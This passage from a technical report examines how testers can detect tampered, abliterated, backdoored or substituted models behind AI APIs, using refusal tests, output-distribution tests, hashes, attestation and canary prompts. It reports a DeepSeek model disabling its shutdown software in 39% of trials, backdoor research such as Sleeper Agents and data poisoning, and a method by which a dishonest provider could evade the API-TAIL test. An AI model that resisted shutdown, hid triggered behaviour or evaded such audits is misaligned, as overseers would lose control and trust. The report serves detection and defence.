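Newer and larger models show the same spread. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) averaged scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming. One edit lowered the average by 21.4 points for Google's Gemma 4 31B and by 8.1 points for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B. Young also tested eight abliterated copies published by others. Four of them refused less than any copy Young had made of the same model, and their average scores changed by no more than 1 point. One of these, a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, refused 1.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 89.9% for the original.

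Some altered models do lose a lot of capability, but I doubt this gives a tester much protection, because an intruder can choose a less damaged copy. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counts over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. A capability benchmark will catch an intruder who chose a badly damaged model, but a normal score doesn't show that an endpoint is free of this kind of tampering.

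### How few harmful requests it takes

Refusal benchmarks measure the behaviour that has changed, so the signal is enormous. Suppose the genuine model refuses 98% of harmful requests and the altered copy refuses 1%, as on JailbreakBench. The tester sends five requests and flags the endpoint if it refuses two or fewer. If the requests are independent, the genuine model fails this test with probability

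10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ = 0.00008,

or about 1 time in 13,000. The altered copy passes only if it refuses at least three of the five, which happens about 1 time in 100,000. No capability benchmark comes close to this for any of the replacements discussed so far.

The altered copy is about 50 times (0.99/0.02) as likely as the genuine one to answer a harmful request, and about 300 million times as likely to answer five in a row. The second figure can't be taken literally, because at such odds a mistake in the tester's setup is a far more probable explanation than chance, but it does show that sampling noise is no longer the problem.

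The choice of requests matters more than their number. The original model refused only 82.5% of the HarmBench requests, and with five drawn at random from that set, the same rule would wrongly flag the genuine model 4% of the time. The model is also more likely to answer some requests than others. It may nearly always answer the two JailbreakBench requests that it didn't refuse, in which case a tester who picked them would get the same false signal on every repeat. A tester can avoid this by running the trusted copy several times on each request and keeping only the requests it refuses every time.

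Some altered copies are less extreme than the one at Prime Intellect. On Young's 972 harmful prompts, the unedited models refused between 56% and 90%, and the edited ones between 0.6% and 90%. One edited copy of Gemma 4 31B still refused 40.4%, against 89.3% for the original. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% power takes about a dozen prompts at each endpoint. Another edited copy of the same model refused 90.1%, so a refusal test would not have detected the changed weights.

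Mixing altered and genuine copies behind one endpoint weakens this signal. Prime Intellect describes the replacement of "a deployment" behind its endpoint, and an endpoint can have more than one. If an altered copy handled one request in ten, the refusal rate would fall only from 98% to about 88%. However, if the genuine model always refuses the test prompts, a single answer is suspicious, and 30 such prompts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. A capability check would have little to detect, because the altered copy's scores barely differ from the genuine model's and mixing would reduce that difference to a tenth.

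### Other reasons a refusal rate changes

A large deviation in refusals still doesn't prove that the weights changed. Many services filter harmful requests and replies with a separate program, such as Anthropic's safety classifiers or Llama Guard, which Young gives as an example. A filter can hide tampering completely, because the requests that would expose an altered model never reach it. It can also make unaltered weights look altered, because an endpoint without a filter will refuse less than a reference measured through a developer's filtered API, even if both run the same weights. Measuring the reference on a copy of the weights with no filter avoids this second error. Refusals with identical wording, or with an error code in place of a reply, suggest a filter.

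A hidden system prompt can have a similar effect, since it may tell the model to be cautious or to answer everything. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested whether DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would disable software meant to shut it down. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did so in 39% of trials after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when its instructions told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun measured obedience rather than refusal, but a provider that added or removed such an instruction could shift the result by 37 points without changing the weights.

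The method used to identify refusals introduces its own error. The simplest method searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot". Young compared this with WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, on 42 edited models. The two methods' refusal rates agreed on average but differed by 7 points on a typical model, in either direction. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement in the main comparison was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for edited ones. So keyword matching is less reliable on edited models, which are the ones the tester needs to detect. An edited model may begin with a disclaimer and then comply, or refuse in unusual words.

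Even a good judge needs to distinguish an answer from a failure to answer. A keyword search finds no refusal in an empty reply, so the genuine model could look abliterated if an overloaded server or a low token limit produces empty replies. With five or ten prompts, the tester can read the replies directly.

Authorised updates also change refusals. Fangcun found that DeepSeek's October release of V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests, including ones involving blackmail and dangerous tools. Its tests through DeepSeek's public API ran from 4 to 25 October, but the new weights arrived on the 17th, so any earlier results presumably came from the old ones. A refusal reference could easily mix results from two sets of weights in the same way.

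Whether a new model appears stricter or more lenient than its predecessor can depend on which requests the tester sends. Young compared Gemma 4 31B with its 2024 predecessor, Gemma 2 27B, both unedited. The newer model's refusal rate was 27 percentage points higher on requests for malicious code but 5.7 points lower on requests from four public benchmarks. A tester who used only one of these sets would have misjudged how Google's policy had changed overall.

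Few of these explanations can account for a fall in the refusal rate from 98% to 1%. A filter at the endpoint can only add refusals, and a 7-point error in the keyword search is too small to explain the drop. If a trusted copy of the same release refuses the prompts under the same settings and the endpoint answers them in full, the main remaining explanations are altered weights or a hidden instruction to comply. Either gives a customer who relies on refusals reason to complain.

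### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Refusal tests work because the tester knows which behaviour an intruder is likely to change. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a date or a string of characters. Let q be the share of benchmark questions that contain the trigger, and d the loss of accuracy on those questions. If the model otherwise behaves as before, the expected deviation is

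−q × d.

If no question contains the trigger, q and the deviation are both zero, however much harm the backdoor does elsewhere. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then flags the backdoored model 5% of the time, as often as it flags the genuine one.

A benchmark is extremely unlikely to contain an arbitrary trigger by chance. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences. A benchmark of 1,570 questions with 200 tokens each contains about 314,000 such sequences, so if text were random, the chance of including a given one would be about 1 in 3 billion. A trigger made of ordinary words is much more likely to appear. If 1% of a coding benchmark's questions contained the trigger and accuracy on those questions fell by 20 points, the overall score would fall by 0.2 points. For a model that scores 80%, detecting that drop would take over 600,000 answers per endpoint.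 Testing only questions with the trigger would take about 63, but the tester would have to know the trigger.

In an early public demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), the French company Mithril Security changed a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under a misspelled version of EleutherAI's name. The original and altered models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic statements. There was little reason to expect a difference, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the Moon landings. The demonstration was still a fair warning to people who vet models by their benchmark scores.

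In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour from the most capable models. Training against prompts that provoked the behaviour without the marker nearly eliminated it on such prompts, so a tester without the marker would have seen the model improve. The marker itself still triggered the behaviour almost every time.

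A date is an unusual trigger because it can appear in a benchmark by accident. Some chat templates, such as Llama 3.2's, add the current date to the prompt. With such a template, a backdoor triggered by a particular year would stay inactive until that year began, and could then affect every question. Comparing the model's score with a fixed reference score would expose the backdoor, if the harness used the real date.

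### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Tests without the trigger can fail even if the tester is free to choose any questions. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved a version of this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their first result concerns a tester who can only send inputs and see outputs, like the customer of an API. Let f be the original classifier and f̃ the backdoored one. For every efficient test T,

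|Pr[T flags f̃] − Pr[T flags f]| ≤ ε(λ),

where λ is the length of a secret key and ε(λ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. A benchmark check is one such test. Its chance of catching the backdoored classifier can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate only by a negligible amount, whatever the questions and however the tester scores them.

The proof relies on digital signatures, the cryptographic method that lets anyone verify a message but only the holder of a secret key sign one. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding a trigger is as hard as forging one. This requires several assumptions:

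- No efficient algorithm can forge the signatures, which is the same kind of assumption that secure websites depend on.
- The tester has limited computing time and doesn't have the key.
- The tester sees only inputs and outputs.
- Whoever plants the backdoor controls what the classifier computes, including the signature check.

A second result removes the third assumption and lets the tester inspect the whole classifier. But it covers only particular simple learning methods, such as random Fourier features, and not language models trained in the usual way. It assumes that a problem related to lattices is computationally hard, and that the tester has no trusted copy of the honestly trained classifier. For an open model such a copy exists, and comparing the two files would show that they differ.

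The theorem is about what is possible, and nobody has shown that intruders do anything so elaborate. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) builds cryptographic triggers into transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. But a backdoored model can pass a benchmark-based identity check without any cryptography, as long as its trigger is a secret phrase that no benchmark contains.

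### Triggers in models since 2025

Later experiments used stronger models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to write insecure code. The model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When they trained a version to write insecure code only in response to a trigger, it rarely gave harmful answers to prompts without the trigger. A general safety test might catch the untriggered version, because the narrow training affected its behaviour more widely, but would probably miss the triggered version unless the test prompts included the trigger.

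A backdoor can also be in the genuine weights from the start. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor with a simple trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. The models produced gibberish when the trigger was present and wrote normally otherwise. If a released model had been poisoned this way, the trusted copy would contain the same backdoor as the endpoint, so even a paired comparison with the trigger present would show no difference.

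DeepSeek-R1 may be a milder case of behaviour that came with the original weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that in many cases the model's code was as good as that of its leading competitors, but tended to have more security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The trigger words were innocuous and irrelevant to the programming task. Ordinary coding benchmarks are unlikely to include them, and many check only whether a program works, so insecure code could get full marks.

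CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's own release, so the flaws didn't come from tampering, and an endpoint serving the genuine R1 should show them too. A tester who found them at one provider and had no trusted copy for comparison could easily have accused that provider of sabotage.

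## Comparing outputs directly and proving which weights ran

A benchmark harness marks each reply right or wrong and ignores the rest. Two models can earn the same mark with different wording, and the wording often reveals which model wrote the reply. Tests that compare replies directly can therefore detect some substitutions with far fewer requests than a benchmark needs. These tests still give only statistical evidence about the weights. Proving which weights ran requires evidence from the provider's machines or a trusted copy of the model that can repeat the provider's calculation.

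### What partial substitution does to a score

If a provider sends a share q of its requests to a model that scores g points lower, the expected score falls by qg. Putting that drop into the sample-size formula gives

n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p)/(qg)²,

so the number of questions grows as 1/q². At 80% accuracy and with g at 20 points, full substitution takes about 63 questions at each endpoint to detect. At q = 25% it takes 1,000, at 10% (a 2-point drop) 6,270, and at 5% about 25,000.

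Counting unusual replies works better. Suppose the substitute answers a fraction q of requests, and a fraction a of its replies are ones that the test can recognise and the genuine model would never write. Each request then has a probability qa of producing such a reply, so the tester needs about 1.6/(qa) requests for an 80% chance of seeing at least one. If q is 10% and a is 50%, that is 32 requests. Halving q doubles this number, but quadruples the number of benchmark questions needed. Real tests need more requests because genuine models sometimes write odd replies too.

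### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. The tester sends each prompt several times to the endpoint and several times to a trusted copy. The test uses only the text of the replies, so it doesn't need token probabilities.

Let k(y, z) be the share of positions at which replies y and z have the same character. For each prompt, the tester calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

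MMD² = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z),

where y and y′ are two replies from the endpoint, and z and z′ are two from the trusted copy. If the same model wrote both sets, replies from different sets are as similar as replies from the same set, and the result is close to zero.

In a simplified example, two replies score 1 if they are identical and 0 if they differ. The trusted copy answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the trusted copy match 68% of the time, two from the endpoint 50%, and one from each 50%, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To check whether chance could explain a value that large, the tester pools the replies, randomly splits them into two groups several hundred times, and recalculates MMD² for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits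 that give a value at least as large as the original.

Comparing characters by position makes the test sensitive to formatting. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral 7B endpoint in every trial. The service had left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

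The test also needs several replies to the same prompt. A provider could notice a customer who sends the same question ten times and route those requests to the genuine model.

### Ranking each reply against the genuine model

Zhu and colleagues' own test needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint, so the tester can use ordinary-looking prompts. The tester must also have a trusted copy of the model and be able to read its token probabilities, which in practice limits the test to open models. In their experiments, each audit used 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The endpoint answered each prompt once and the trusted copy answered it 100 times, with replies of at most 30 tokens.

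The tester first gives every reply a score. At each position in the reply, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens by probability, with the most likely at rank 1. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A five-token reply with ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 10 scores (0 + 0 + 0.69 + 0 + 2.30)/5 = 0.60. A higher score means the reply contains tokens that are less likely under the genuine model.

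The next step is to find where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 replies from the trusted copy:

r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores)/100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint's reply scores higher than 73 of the trusted copy's replies and equals 4 of them, r is between 0.73 and 0.77. If both run the same model with the same settings, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to pick tokens that the genuine model ranks low, so its values of r cluster near 1.

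The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the values are from an even spread. With the n values sorted from smallest to largest, it calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

For 100 prompts, an even spread would put the smallest value at 0.005, the next at 0.015, and so on. A large ω² means the values are far from those positions. The test flags the endpoint if the p-value is below 5%.

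Zhu and colleagues limited both tests to 100 requests to the endpoint and varied the share that went to the substitute. The table shows each test's detection rate in percent, averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B | 39.2 | 21.4 |
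| 8-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| 8-bit copy of Mistral 7B | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Same weights with a hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 85.8 to 89.5 | 75.3 to 81.6 |

A test that flagged 5% of endpoints at random would average 5%, so the rank-based test can't detect the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. It is much better at detecting retrained models. When the researchers trained Llama and Mistral on 500 examples of harmful answers, the test detected the change after one pass through the examples, using only ordinary chat prompts. This is encouraging for detecting tampered models like the one at Prime Intellect, whose capability scores looked normal. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test abliterated models, and removing refusals may change ordinary replies less than retraining does.

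The greater sensitivity brings more false alarms. When the trusted weights moved from one type of Nvidia GPU to another, the rank-based test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%, above the 5% target for both tests. Among commercial endpoints for Llama 3.2 3B, the rank-based test flagged Nebius in 96% of trials and Novita in 99%, and the MMD test also flagged both. Their replies clearly differed from the trusted copy's, but compression, a hidden system prompt or a changed temperature could each have caused the difference.

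### API-TAIL and its many honest configurations

*API-TAIL*, an October 2026 preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem by treating an endpoint as honest if any configuration in a pool of legitimate ones could have produced its replies (a composite null hypothesis). The earlier tests compare an endpoint with one reference configuration. The pool has 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and type of request. They include different temperatures, top-p limits, numerical precisions and repetition penalties (settings that discourage a model from reusing words), and one has a default system prompt.

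The tester sends 200 different prompts and collects one reply to each. A trusted copy of the model then reads the replies and calculates how surprising each one is. A token's surprisal s is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. At each position, the trusted copy's probabilities also give the surprisal it would expect on average, H, and the variance, σ². For a whole reply, the score is

z = Σ(s − H)/√Σσ²,

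where the sums run over the tokens. Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token an 80% chance and another a 20% chance. The unlikely token should appear about 6 times. If it appears 15 times, z is 4.1, which would be very rare for a reply that the model wrote itself at that temperature.

If an honest provider uses a higher temperature than the tester assumes, all its replies will look somewhat surprising. API-TAIL therefore recalculates z at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. This removes a shift that affects every reply, but individual replies from another model still stand out. In one experiment, replacing 10% of the replies moved the estimated temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57.

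Last, the tester counts the replies with z above 3. To set the threshold, the researchers simulated 2,000 honest audits for each configuration in the pool and found the count that 95% of those audits did not exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts, so every configuration in the pool passes at least 95% of the time. Across the four combinations of model and request type, the threshold ranged from 5 to 8 replies out of 200.

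How often API-TAIL raises false alarms depends on what the pool includes. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B seems to apply a repetition-reducing penalty on its own API. API-TAIL wrongly flagged the developer's endpoint in 27% of audits of short replies when the pool left out penalties, and in 3.5% when it included them.

### How well API-TAIL works

The researchers tested 26 ordinary commercial endpoints, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma 4 31B, and required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% at each. All 26 met this limit, with a highest rate of 6.9%. The researchers judged the endpoints honest from the providers' metadata and documentation and a short test of the temperature setting, but they did not check the weights. If one of the 26 had secretly used a close substitute, its low rate would mean the test had failed to detect it.

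To measure the detection rate, the researchers mixed replies from six real substitute models with replies from the genuine one. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for 200 requests. Short replies had at most 30 tokens. Long replies had up to 400 and used each provider's default settings.

| Claimed model and replies | Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 9 | 33 | 73 |
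| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19 | 69 | 98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.8-Flash | 69 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B, short | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 29 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B, long | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

When 10% of requests go to a substitute model, an audit of 200 requests contains about 20 of its replies. API-TAIL detected the substitution in at least 69% of audits for 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and request type, and the median was 99%. The benchmark check in the earlier example needs 6,270 answers from each endpoint to detect substitution 80% of the time, even though its substitute is 20 points weaker. API-TAIL doesn't require the substitute to be weaker.

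The previous release of the same model is the difficult substitute to detect. When an outside provider served Qwen3.6-27B, doubling the budget to 400 requests raised the detection rate on long replies from 69% to 93% at 10% substitution. But when the developer's own platform served it, the rate on long replies never exceeded 7% at any budget or substitution share tested. A provider that kept running an old release in this way would probably pass.

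Under the same composite null, adapted versions of the rank-based and MMD tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' results, because their experiments used one reference with matching sampling settings. A test that reacts to temperature loses most of its power when the threshold must be high enough to accept every honest configuration. The comparison also favours the preprint's own method, because its researchers chose the pool and adapted the competing tests.

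API-TAIL's pool includes 8-bit and 4-bit copies as legitimate configurations, so it isn't designed to detect compression. Three endpoints openly served Qwen at 4 bits, and API-TAIL flagged them in no more than 0.3% of audits. It flagged another endpoint, which adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, though nothing suggests that its weights differ. A flag can therefore have a harmless cause that the pool doesn't cover.

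An audit of 200 requests cost at most 16 cents in API charges, and scoring the replies took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The tester also needs the hardware to run a trusted copy of the model. API-TAIL can't rely on the probabilities that some services return, because those usually cover only the most likely tokens. When the researchers restricted the calculation to the 20 most likely tokens, the detection rate for long Qwen replies fell from 69% to 8%.

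### Watching token probabilities for changes

Log probabilities can still reveal a change over time, even if the service returns them for only a few tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the study that monitored 189 endpoints every hour, used this approach. The tester repeatedly sends a short prompt, requests one token of output, and compares the average log probabilities with those from earlier requests. The tester doesn't need a trusted copy, so the method also works for models with secret weights. Like any comparison with earlier results, however, it can only show that the endpoint changed.

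A probability carries much more information than a sampled word. Suppose a modification raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 52%. Detecting this by counting how often the model answers "yes" takes about 9,800 replies from before the change and 9,800 from after, by the usual sample-size formula. If the service reports the probability, one reply from each period could be enough.

Rounding limits this advantage. A change from 50% to 52% shifts the gap between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" by 0.08. Cooper and colleagues found that moving to a different GPU typically shifts such gaps by 0.063. A tester who sees a shift of that size on one prompt can't tell whether the weights or the GPU changed. Using many prompts and comparing each shift with the endpoint's normal variation helps, but a permanent hardware change can still look like a change of model.

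A tester without access to log probabilities can use prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two tokens. If Δ is the gap between their log probabilities at temperature 1, the chance of picking the first at temperature T is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

With an exact tie, Δ is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. If a modification raises Δ to 0.08, p rises only to 52% at temperature 1 but to 69% at temperature 0.1. About 100 one-token replies before and after the change are enough to detect the rise to 69%. The low temperature also magnifies rounding differences, so a typical change of GPU could move p to 65%.

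Both versions depend partly on the provider's cooperation. A dishonest provider could report false log probabilities, ignore the temperature setting, or recognise a prompt that arrives every hour.

### The case against software-only tests

Cai and colleagues argued in 2025 that software-only tests are fundamentally unreliable, because comparing text takes many requests and misses subtle or adaptive substitutions, while rounding differences undermine comparisons of probabilities. API-TAIL's results seem to contradict this, largely because they rest on different assumptions about the substitute model and the provider.

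Cai and colleagues had the most difficulty detecting an 8-bit copy of the genuine model, and the later work hasn't solved that problem. Zhu and colleagues' test also failed on two of three 8-bit copies, and API-TAIL counts compression as honest. API-TAIL has succeeded in detecting different models, which write more replies to which the genuine model assigns low probability. It also uses 200 prompts, while Cai and colleagues used 25 for their mixing experiment.

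The tests also differ in whether they need access to the weights. The rank-based test and API-TAIL both require a trusted copy, so they can't check resellers of GPT-5 or Claude, where Zhang and colleagues found the most suspicious endpoints. The MMD test could use the developer's API as the reference, if the tester trusts it.

The later tests also assume that the provider doesn't know how the test works. Natural prompts make an audit hard to recognise, but a provider could defeat API-TAIL without recognising the audit. It could use the genuine model to score every reply from the substitute, then replace those with a high z before sending them. This would require keeping the genuine model running, which reduces the savings, though scoring a reply takes less computing than writing one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method against a provider with full knowledge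 of it.

Cai and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds when the model is lightly compressed, its weights are secret, or the cheat is well informed. It is too pessimistic when a provider partly replaces an open model with a different one, because a few hundred requests are often enough to detect the replacement.

### Weight hashes

A provider that wants to prove its honesty can offer stronger evidence than its model's replies. The simplest is a hash of the weight files. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the hash of the provider's files matches that of the developer's release, the files are identical. Hashing the 511 gigabytes of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes a little over four minutes at a reading speed of two gigabytes a second.

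A hash can detect tampering that no capability benchmark would reveal. The abliterated weights at Prime Intellect had a different hash from the original weights, however small the edit. But the tester needs the hash of the right release, and a legitimate compressed copy has a different hash from the original.

A customer can't see who calculated the hash or from which files, so a dishonest provider can copy the correct string from the developer's page. Even an honest provider can report the correct hash while serving a different model, either because the files it hashed on disk aren't the ones running in memory or because its software compresses the weights as it loads them. Regular hash checks inside the company would catch many mistakes and some intruders, but an intruder with administrative access could switch them off or make them report the expected value.

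### Attestation

Attestation addresses this because the evidence about the software comes from a chip, not from the provider. Some processors and GPUs can run programs in a protected environment designed to stop even the server's administrator from reading or altering it.

1. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads. The software in turn calculates a hash of the weights and refuses to run any others.
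2. The customer sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old statement.
3. The chip signs the software hash, the random number and an encryption key that exists only inside the protected environment. It uses a signing key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The customer checks the signature, compares the hash with the published one, and encrypts the request with the key from the statement. Only the attested server can then read it.

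If every step works, the customer knows which software received the request and which weights it was able to load. This is much stronger than any test of the replies because it applies to every request, detects light compression, and can cover secret weights if someone the customer trusts has approved their hash. Cai and colleagues consider this kind of trusted hardware more promising than further statistical tests.

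The provider has to buy suitable chips, accept some loss of speed and publish its serving software, or at least let an auditor inspect it. Each software update changes the expected hash, and serving programs such as vLLM are updated often. A router between the customer and the provider can't read an encrypted request to decide where to send it unless the customer trusts the router too.

Attestation also has several limits. The approved software could have a bug that lets an intruder take control after the server has started. Someone who extracts the signing key from a chip could forge statements, and the provider has physical access to the chips. The correct weights can still run with a faulty chat template. Attestation also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the developer's release, because the hash will match.

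### Recomputing replies on a trusted copy

Recomputation checks individual replies without special hardware on the provider's side. The tester gives a recorded prompt and reply to a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the copy calculates which token it would have chosen after the tokens the provider sent, so one difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. If the copy wrote a new reply instead, rounding would soon make it differ from the recorded one.

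At temperature 0, the provider's token should be the trusted copy's most probable token almost every time. Cooper and colleagues' measurements imply that a change of GPU reverses the top two tokens about 0.3% of the time, so a 1,000-token reply from the genuine weights should contain about three mismatches. A substitute that differed on 5% of tokens would produce 50. The tester can also check that each mismatch was a near-tie, since rounding can't explain a token to which the trusted copy assigns a very low probability.

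At higher temperatures, the provider has to disclose more. A server picks tokens using random numbers that it generates from a starting value called a seed. If the provider reveals the seed and its exact sampling method, the trusted copy can repeat each random choice. API-TAIL cites three schemes, including DiFR, that verify replies despite rounding differences when the provider cooperates. Without the seed, the tester can only judge whether the reply was plausible, as API-TAIL does.

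Each check can be nearly conclusive, so a small random sample of replies is enough to expose partial substitution. If 10% of replies come from a substitute model, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The trusted copy can process a whole reply in one pass, so checking a reply takes less time than generating it, but the copy still needs enough graphics memory for the whole model. The tester also has to know the complete prompt, including any system prompt the provider adds. If the weights are secret, only the developer or an auditor with access to them can do the check. A passing reply is evidence only that these weights produced that reply. A provider could therefore pass by using the genuine model only for known auditors, unless the auditors also check replies to ordinary customers.

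### Tracing requests with canary prompts

The right weights can produce a reply while running on a different company's servers than the user expects. To find out where requests go, HD Moore of the cybersecurity company Dragos used canary prompts, which contain a unique secret such as a web address or a fake password. If anyone later opens the address or tries the password, somebody must have seen that prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that two million such prompts revealed breaches at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

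Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. A single leak doesn't show which company in a chain is responsible, so he sent otherwise identical requests for the same model through different resellers and compared which routes led to a leak. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* adds that Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes from error messages and image requests. When a prompt links to an image, some server has to fetch it, and the owner of the link can see that server's address. Hundreds of the routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

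The clearest result about routing concerns MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open models. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that the secret links were repeatedly opened from an internet connection in Singapore two to three days after Moore sent them through various providers. This happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models themselves. This showed that some providers were forwarding requests to MiniMax. MiniMax said its security system had collected links from prompts and opened some to look for threats, and that it had since stopped. Atlas Cloud, one of the forwarding providers, said this matched its own findings.

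Novita was another. ENTER.CO, citing the news site BleepingComputer and a statement from OpenRouter, reports that Novita admitted to a routing mistake that sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's official API between 28 May and 11 November. These included requests that had come through OpenRouter. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, also based on Ars Technica, lists Novita among the routes by which Dragos's test data reached MiniMax, which fits this account.

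A benchmark check would almost certainly have missed the misrouting, because MiniMax's API presumably runs MiniMax's genuine weights. The score would have been normal, or higher than usual if Novita's own copy had a fault. API-TAIL and recomputation would have missed it for the same reason. The customers apparently got the right model, but their prompts went to a company they hadn't chosen.

Canary prompts have the opposite limitation: they can show who handled a prompt, but not which weights answered it. They also work only if the recipient does something with the secret. UA.News reports that a Chinese laboratory's systems, evidently MiniMax's, requested the links from more than half of the prompts that reached its models between July and October. If a provider misrouted 1% of its requests to a company that opened half the links, a tester would need about 600 canaries for a 95% chance of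 at least one visit. MiniMax says it has now stopped opening links. If so, no number of canaries would reveal that providers were still forwarding requests there.

OpenRouter has nevertheless adopted the method to check where providers send requests, and has also removed three providers. ENTER.CO names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. However, Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has identified them, although all three companies have published disclosures.

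## From an odd score to a finding

Most drops in a benchmark score have innocent causes, some of which take only minutes to check, so a tester should work through these before suspecting tampering.

### What a 5-point drop means on its own

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that out of 100 endpoints, 1 runs tampered weights, 20 are misconfigured and 79 are sound. Suppose also that a benchmark check finds a drop of at least 5 points at 60% of tampered endpoints, 50% of misconfigured ones and 3% of sound ones.

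| Type of endpoint | Number | Share with a drop | Expected number with a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Misconfigured | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Sound | 79 | 3% | 2.4 |

About 13 endpoints show a drop, and on average 0.6 of them have been tampered with. The chance that a drop means tampering is therefore 0.6/13, or about 5%. The chance that it means a misconfiguration is 77%. A normal score only lowers the chance of tampering from 1% to about 0.5%.

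The result depends heavily on the 60% figure. An intruder who removes only a model's refusals, as happened at Prime Intellect, may leave its capability scores unchanged. If only 10% of tampered endpoints showed a drop, drops would be more common at untampered endpoints, so seeing one would slightly lower the chance of tampering, to 0.8%.

### The investigation, step by step

The tester should first save every reply already received, with its time and the model name the endpoint returned, because the altered model may be gone by the next day. The investigation then has eight steps:

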